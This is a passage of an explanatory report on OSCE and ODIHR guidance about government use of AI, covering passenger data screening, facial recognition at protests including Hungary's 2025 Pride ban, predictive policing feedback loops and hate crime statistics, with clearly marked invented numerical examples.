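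The submission doesn't mention AI, but the 2021 border brief links broad definitions of terrorism to arbitrary watchlists, and software makes the consequences worse. Suppose the state in the earlier example also lists 200 peaceful protesters. The same system finds 225 of the 250 people on the list and still produces about 1,000 false alerts. Because the agency counts alerts for listed protesters as correct, its share of correct alerts rises from 4% to 18%, although the system still finds only 45 terrorists. A test of the software would show an improvement, and only someone who can examine why each person is on the list would notice the problem.

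In Belarus, nobody outside the government can do that, according to Human Constanta (2026), a Belarusian human rights group. The security service, the KGB, can put people on the official terrorist list because of an accusation, without a conviction, and doesn't disclose its reasoning. In July 2024, Belarus joined the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security bloc that includes Russia, China and most of Central Asia. The bloc keeps a shared database of people its members call terrorists, extremists or separatists, but publishes neither the criteria for inclusion nor a procedure for removal. Human Constanta works largely from open sources because Belarus restricts access to court records and conceals statistics, so its evidence is stronger on how the lists work than on how many people they have harmed across borders.

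The group was answering a call from ODIHR for submissions on how states oversee the human rights effects of their counter-terrorism measures. It recommended that independent bodies with binding powers review listings, and that states disclose their use of automated systems and facial recognition. ODIHR does not appear to have published any findings from the call yet.

### The EU court's ruling on passenger data

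When ODIHR wrote the 2021 brief, a challenge to the EU's PNR Directive was still pending. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 21 June 2022. It upheld the directive but limited the powers it gives states to what is strictly necessary, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). States may not process passenger data from all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable.

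The court also shortened the time that states may keep data on passengers entering or leaving the EU to six months in principle, according to *Court ruling on passenger data* by Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament and a critic of the scheme. This supports ODIHR's doubts about the five-year period. But the court accepted the screening of every passenger on flights into and out of the EU, which the digital rights network EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022).

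The court went further on self-learning systems than ODIHR, which had asked only for human control, testing and transparency. The directive lets authorities assess passengers against "pre-determined" criteria. As the legal analysis *A Directive altered beyond recognition* explains, the court held that this wording rules out machine learning that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review.

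Breyer described the ruling as a ban on black-box machine learning for scoring passengers. The wording quoted in the analysis is narrower and might allow a model that people train, review and then leave unchanged. Such a model could still be unlawful, because the court doubted that passengers could effectively challenge a result that nobody can explain.

The judgment also reports that in 2018 and 2019, staff checks found that at least five out of six people flagged by automated processing were false positives. That share is lower than in the invented example, and the court still considered the system suitable for its purpose. Its ruling doesn't bind the 30 participating States outside the EU, where no comparable judgment supports ODIHR's advice.

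### Stricter and more favourable views of AI

Saul published a Swiss-funded position paper on AI in counter-terrorism in October 2025. It covers much more than ODIHR's border brief, including surveillance and military targeting. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), a note for an event about the paper, global rules on AI should not exempt national security, border security or law enforcement. In an interview with Baroni (2026), in *[Interview] UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul*, Saul also called for independent regulators with the power and expertise to inspect secret systems.

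This is consistent with ODIHR's position but more specific about who should do the inspecting. It is unclear whether ODIHR contributed to the paper. Saul drew on outside submissions, including one from Starling Lab (2026), a research group at Stanford, but ODIHR was not on the panel that discussed the paper in Geneva in March 2026.

ODIHR did contribute to Saul's separate work on defining terrorism, which led to a revised model definition that same month. As Saul summarised it for Baroni, the definition covers serious crimes in which someone deliberately kills or badly injures people to frighten the public, coerce a government or advance a political or ideological goal. The last aim would make the definition wider than the test ODIHR recommends, which requires an intention to terrorise or coerce. The definition also exempts democratic protest, a safeguard ODIHR supports.

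Privacy International is stricter than ODIHR. It argues that some of the risks of AI in counter-terrorism can't be adequately reduced, and that governments shouldn't design or deploy such tools until they have shown they can comply with human rights law. ODIHR also wants an assessment before deployment, but generally assumes that safeguards can make a system acceptable.

At the Geneva event, Privacy International added that an AI assessment alone should not count as reasonable suspicion, because it is only a probability. That reason would also rule out a witness's identification or an informant's tip, which are uncertain too. Better reasons are that the probability may be very low, as in the example where 4% of alerts were right, and that the officer may be unable to explain what produced the assessment.

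The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Resolution on Artificial Intelligence and the Fight Against Terrorism* (2024) is more favourable. The Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, sees potential in using AI to search financial and communications data for signs of terrorist planning or recruitment. It recommends that states develop tools to detect and monitor terrorist activity, with human control, transparency and respect for privacy. But it doesn't specify how accurate these tools must be or what should happen after an alert.

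ODIHR does not appear to have published detailed guidance on this kind of searching either. Its overview page, *Protecting human rights while countering terrorism*, lists no guidance on AI, and the 2021 brief covers people who cross borders. A bank customer or phone user flagged by a similar system in their own country would have to rely on the general tests of necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination.

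## What has ODIHR said about facial recognition, predictive policing and hate crime data?

ODIHR has given much less advice on AI in everyday policing than on AI at borders. For facial recognition at protests, it has older principles on filming crowds and a research paper in preparation. Predictive policing appears in the 2021 border brief only in a footnote. ODIHR has gathered hate crime data for many years, but its guidance on that data covers how to record crimes properly and does not address AI.

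### Identifying people at protests

Police have long filmed demonstrations, but identifying people in the footage took so much work that they usually did it only for a few suspects. Facial recognition lets them try to identify everyone filmed, including people who only marched.

In May 2026, ODIHR presented ongoing research on surveillance of peaceful assemblies at a side event of a Supplementary Human Dimension Meeting, an OSCE human rights conference, in Vienna. According to ODIHR's event announcement, *Surveillance of Peaceful Assemblies*, the study examines such surveillance across the OSCE region, gaps in accountability, existing safeguards, and ways for independent bodies to monitor the police. ODIHR lists facial recognition among the tools that may discourage people from attending assemblies. The announcement contains no method or findings, and ODIHR does not appear to have published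 the paper yet, so police forces can't use it as guidance.

The work on monitoring could fill a gap in ODIHR's observation of assemblies, because observers in the street can't tell whether police later run the footage through facial recognition. In its annual report for 2025, ODIHR says it published six reports on assemblies it had observed and trained staff from the ombuds offices of Slovakia and Georgia in its methods.

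ODIHR's main existing guidance is the *Guidelines on Freedom of Peaceful Assembly*, written with the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The 2010 edition advises police not to routinely film or photograph assemblies to gather intelligence, because this can discourage people from taking part. It states that watching people in public doesn't necessarily interfere with their privacy, but that recording them and systematically processing the data may. A third edition followed in 2019.

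These principles count strongly against using facial recognition to scan a peaceful crowd, because checking every face against a database is clearly systematic processing. But this conclusion applies advice about cameras to a much more powerful technology. It is unclear whether any of ODIHR's legal opinions on assembly laws deals with facial recognition directly.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on police use of facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In 2019, Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The court accepted that police had used facial recognition to identify him from images online and then to find and arrest him in the metro. It found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. For the 46 states still under the court's jurisdiction, the ruling is a firmer basis for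 objecting to such searches than anything ODIHR has published.

### Hungary's 2025 laws

On 18 March 2025, Viktor Orbán's majority in the Hungarian parliament introduced a bill against Pride marches and passed it within a day, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's statement *Legislating Fear* (2025). The law prohibits assemblies that breach a 2021 ban on showing or promoting homosexuality and gender transition to children. Participants can be fined up to €500 and organisers can be jailed for up to a year, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*.

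The law also widened the use of facial recognition. Since 2016, the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences has run a system that searches official photographs for a match with a picture of an unknown person. ECNL (2025), a European group that works on civil society law, explains that police could previously use the system only for infractions that carried a custodial sentence, but can now use it for any infraction, including taking part in a banned assembly. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025) calls this disproportionate because the seriousness of the offence no longer matters. In a later joint submission to a UN expert, the Committee added that the authorities can collect the fines as taxes and that people have no effective remedy.

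The law would fare badly under the test in ODIHR's 2021 border brief. It gives the searches a legal basis, but identifying a whole crowd is hard to call strictly necessary when the only offence is attending a peaceful march. The burden also falls mainly on LGBTQ people and their supporters. More accurate software wouldn't help, because it would only let police fine more of them.

ODIHR does not appear to have responded publicly to the law. In the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA human rights leaders criticize Hungary's recent anti-LGBTQ+ measures* (2025), three leaders of the Assembly's human rights committee condemned the ban as a violation of Hungary's OSCE commitments. They speak as parliamentarians, so their statement doesn't provide the legal analysis that an ODIHR opinion would.

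Whether the law also breaches the EU AI Act depends partly on timing. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, argued that the law does breach it, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. The Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions for serious crime, terrorism and missing people. Hungary could reply that its system works on still images after the event. The Act counts short delays as real-time to prevent evasion, so a match within minutes would probably fall under the ban. If police searched the footage a week later, the Act would treat the system as high-risk and restrict its use but not ban it.

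Budapest Pride took place on 28 June 2025 despite a police ban that the courts had first blocked and then upheld, according to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*. The mayor, Gergely Karácsony, had declared Pride a city event, and the police did not intervene. Czene (2026) reports in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* that prosecutors later charged Karácsony and the organiser of a banned march in Pécs, but dropped both cases after the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 21 April 2026 that the 2021 ban broke EU law.

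Orbán had by then lost the April election to Péter Magyar. The police allowed the 2026 march, although the assembly ban was still in force. Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, told Czene that the police seemed to have followed the government's wishes in both years. The rules allowing biometric surveillance also remained in force, according to Kárpáti's press review for the Hungarian station Klubrádió, *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*.

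On 13 October 2026, Hungary's parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the anti-LGBTQ provisions from the 2021 law, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation* (2026). Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026) reports that human rights advocates welcomed the vote and asked for a review of other discriminatory laws from the Orbán years. Neither outlet mentions any change to the facial recognition rules.

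The assembly ban refers back to the 2021 provisions, so removing them probably leaves the ban with little effect. The power to use facial recognition for any infraction doesn't depend on those provisions. Unless parliament has repealed that power separately, police could use it against people at any assembly a future government bans, not only Pride.

### Does surveillance keep people away?

The argument that facial recognition deters protesters depends partly on how likely they are to be identified. If police can identify only one marcher in 1,000, a €500 fine costs each marcher 50 cents on average. If software lets them identify half the crowd, the average cost rises to €250. Some marchers also risk more than a fine, such as a gay teacher who isn't out to their employer.

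Much of the literature asserts this effect or argues from law. INCLO's *Summary of Joint Submission for UNSR Report on Surveillance and Protest* (2025), from an international network of civil liberties groups, says that surveillance tools chill protest but offers no measurements. Gabrielli, a legal scholar, examines the human rights implications in *The Use of Facial Recognition Technologies in the Context of Peaceful Protest* (2025).

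There is some empirical evidence of a chilling effect, though most of it is indirect. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, some Londoners, especially younger people, said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition, but people don't always do what they say they will in surveys. Daragh Murray and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe for *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (2024), and found that fear of surveillance had changed how they spoke, met and organised. Interviews like these show that the effect exists for some people, but not how many it deters from protesting.

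Budapest doesn't fit the theory well. Robson (2026) reports in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures* that an estimated quarter of a million people joined the banned march in 2025, and the organisers put the figure at 350,000 to 400,000. In 2026, without a police ban but in extreme heat, the organisers counted at least 50,000. HVG's *Itt vannak a legjobb képek* (2026) attributes much of the 2025 turnout to opposition to the government more than support for the LGBTQ community. The ban and the threat of identification therefore didn't prevent a large turnout, and the political anger around them may have increased it.

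But even when turnout is large, some people may have stayed away, and they may be the ones with the most to lose. A huge crowd also protects its members, because police can't easily fine 250,000 people, while a few hundred marchers in a small town don't have that protection. Facial recognition probably deters some people, but the evidence doesn't show that it reliably reduces turnout.

### The UN's stricter rule

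The UN has gone further than ODIHR. In March 2024, Clément Nyaletsossi Voule, then UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly, released a toolkit for police that rejects the use of facial recognition to identify peaceful protesters. Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors* reports that the toolkit also opposes any "blanket authorization" for digital technologies at protests, and covers drones, CCTV and devices that intercept phone signals. The UN Human Rights Office took the same position on Hungary in a statement reported in Daily News Hungary's *The United Nations slams Hungary for new anti-LGBTIQ+ law banning Pride march*.

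In its event announcement, ODIHR raises concerns about legality, necessity, proportionality and oversight, but doesn't say that police should never identify peaceful participants. In the 2021 border brief, it only asks states to reconsider facial recognition. A case-by-case test gives police more room to argue that a particular use is justified. The UN's rule is easier to apply because an officer can know in advance what it forbids.

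The rule is still hard to apply if, for example, ten people in a crowd of 5,000 throw bottles and police want to find them. If officers take pictures of those ten from the footage and search for only their faces, they can leave the peaceful marchers alone, but if they scan the live crowd, the software has to process everyone's face. ODIHR's forthcoming paper would be more useful if it addressed this distinction and specified how long police may keep the footage.

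### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. It is unclear whether ODIHR has said much about it since a footnote in its 2021 border brief. The brief's advice on algorithms could also apply to police patrols, but ODIHR wrote it for border control.

The main danger is a feedback loop like the one in the earlier visa example. Police tend to find more crime where they patrol, and software trained on their records can send them back to the same places. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which is separate from ODIHR, simulated this in *Bias in Algorithms* (2022). The simulated software sent patrols to neighbourhoods where it predicted crime, then learned from the crimes that police detected and victims reported. The agency found that feedback loops can form easily, particularly when victims report few crimes or when reporting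 rates differ between neighbourhoods. A simulation can't show how often this happens in real police forces, but it does show that a loop can form without anyone intending it.

In a simpler example of the loop, with invented numbers, two districts have the same amount of crime, but last month's records show 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. The police have ten patrols, and each finds five offences a month wherever it goes.

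- **Patrols in proportion to recorded crime.** Six patrols find 30 offences in the first district, and four find 20 in the second. The split is still 60 to 40, so the old records look correct.
- **All patrols to the district with more recorded crime.** They find 50 offences in the first district and none in the second, which now looks free of crime.
- **Proportional patrols plus reports from victims.** If residents also report 50 offences in each district, the totals are 80 and 70. The gap shrinks every month.

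Reports from victims correct the error only if people in both districts are equally willing to call the police, and people in a neighbourhood that distrusts the police may be less willing. As with the visa tool, checking the forecasts against the agency's own records wouldn't reveal the problem. Police could instead send some patrols to randomly chosen areas, or compare their records with surveys that ask residents whether they have been victims of crime.

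The EU AI Act bans AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, but it doesn't ban forecasts of where crime will happen, the kind the agency simulated. Detailed advice from ODIHR on such forecasts would therefore be useful even within the EU.

### Hate crime data

Police records are also the main problem in hate crime work, but here they usually contain too little information. A hate crime is a criminal act with a bias motive, such as an assault on someone because of their religion. If the officer records only an assault, the motive is missing from the statistics.

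ODIHR's *Hate crime* web page describes its hate crime dataset as the world's largest. According to *Our methodology*, each government appoints a contact person who fills in an online questionnaire about the country's laws, police and court figures, support for victims, and notable cases. ODIHR checks that the information covers the right year and fits the OSCE's definition of a hate crime, and consults the contact before publishing it on 16 November.

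Civil society groups and international organisations also send cases to ODIHR, which reviews thousands of them and follows up on details. ODIHR publishes these cases as "incidents" because it can't verify that they were crimes. It also can't always tell when two groups have reported the same attack.

For 2022, 46 of the 57 participating States sent ODIHR information on hate crime, and 40 provided statistics. About half of all participating States (29) broke the statistics down by motive, showing how many recorded attacks were, for example, antisemitic or anti-Roma. ODIHR has continued to report annually since.

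Even complete figures are hard to compare. Police in England and Wales record more than 100,000 hate crimes a year, while Italy, with a similar population, has usually reported fewer than 2,000. Italy is very unlikely to have so much less hate crime. ODIHR warns that a high figure may reflect a broader definition or better recording, and that a high count from civil society groups may reflect their greater capacity to monitor.

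Neither of the two ODIHR web pages mentions automated tools, either for ODIHR's own analysis or as a recommendation to states. ODIHR's help with data consists of training police and prosecutors and advising authorities on how to record and collect cases.

ODIHR doesn't apply its warnings to AI, but they suggest that any such tool would face serious limits. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 hate crimes a year. In one, victims report 40% of them and police record the motive in half of those cases, which gives 2,000 recorded hate crimes. In the other, victims report 10% and police record the motive in a tenth of those, which gives 100. A model trained on these records would rate the first country as 20 times more dangerous. If the second country then trained its police to record motives better, the model would wrongly show a surge in hate crime.

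A more promising use would be software that flags police reports where an officer may have missed a bias motive. But developers would need many correctly labelled cases to train and test it, and the states that most need the help have the fewest of them. Software to find duplicate incidents would be easier to build and probably less risky, because a person could check each suggested match and a mistake wouldn't make anyone a suspect.

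### The OSCE's own police unit

The OSCE's Strategic Police Matters Unit, in the Secretariat in Vienna, also works on police technology and is much more enthusiastic about AI than ODIHR. It has published summaries of two expert meetings, though neither summary is an official OSCE position.

The OSCE's *Harnessing New Technologies to Enhance Crime Analysis* (2025), which summarises an October 2024 meeting, recommends AI for transcribing recordings, cleaning up old databases, identifying suspects and finding crime patterns. It presents predictive policing as useful but acknowledges that biased data could lead police to target certain communities too heavily. *The Use of New & Emerging Technologies for Crime Investigations* (2025) covers a March 2025 meeting with the UK Home Office. It gives examples of police using AI to analyse CCTV footage and intercepted messages between criminals, and notes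 that no international framework ensures transparency about AI in investigations.

The unit and ODIHR agree on many safeguards. The 2024 meeting's recommendations include human rights impact assessments before deployment, regular audits for bias, human involvement in important decisions, and ways for people to challenge results. Another is that states consider an independent body to oversee AI in the public sector. As written, these recommendations are close to what ODIHR asks for at borders.

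However, the two bodies start from different assumptions. ODIHR asks whether a state needs a system at all, while the unit's summary of the 2024 meeting treats AI analysis of large datasets as a coming "necessity" and focuses on responsible use. ODIHR also tells states to refrain from using untested tools at borders, while the 2025 summary describes police as too averse to risk and recommends pilot projects and a culture that "tolerates controlled failure". A pilot that transcribes old recordings could fit both approaches, but a live trial of facial recognition at a demonstration would be much harder to reconcile with ODIHR's, because a failure could lead police to stop an innocent person.

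The unit also makes a case for AI that ODIHR largely leaves out. The OSCE summary of the 2024 meeting argues that software can reduce human prejudice, and that correcting an algorithm is much easier than retraining analysts. Correction can be easier once someone has found the error. But in the patrol example, the software's results make the error look like a fact about the district, so police could use the software for years without noticing the error.
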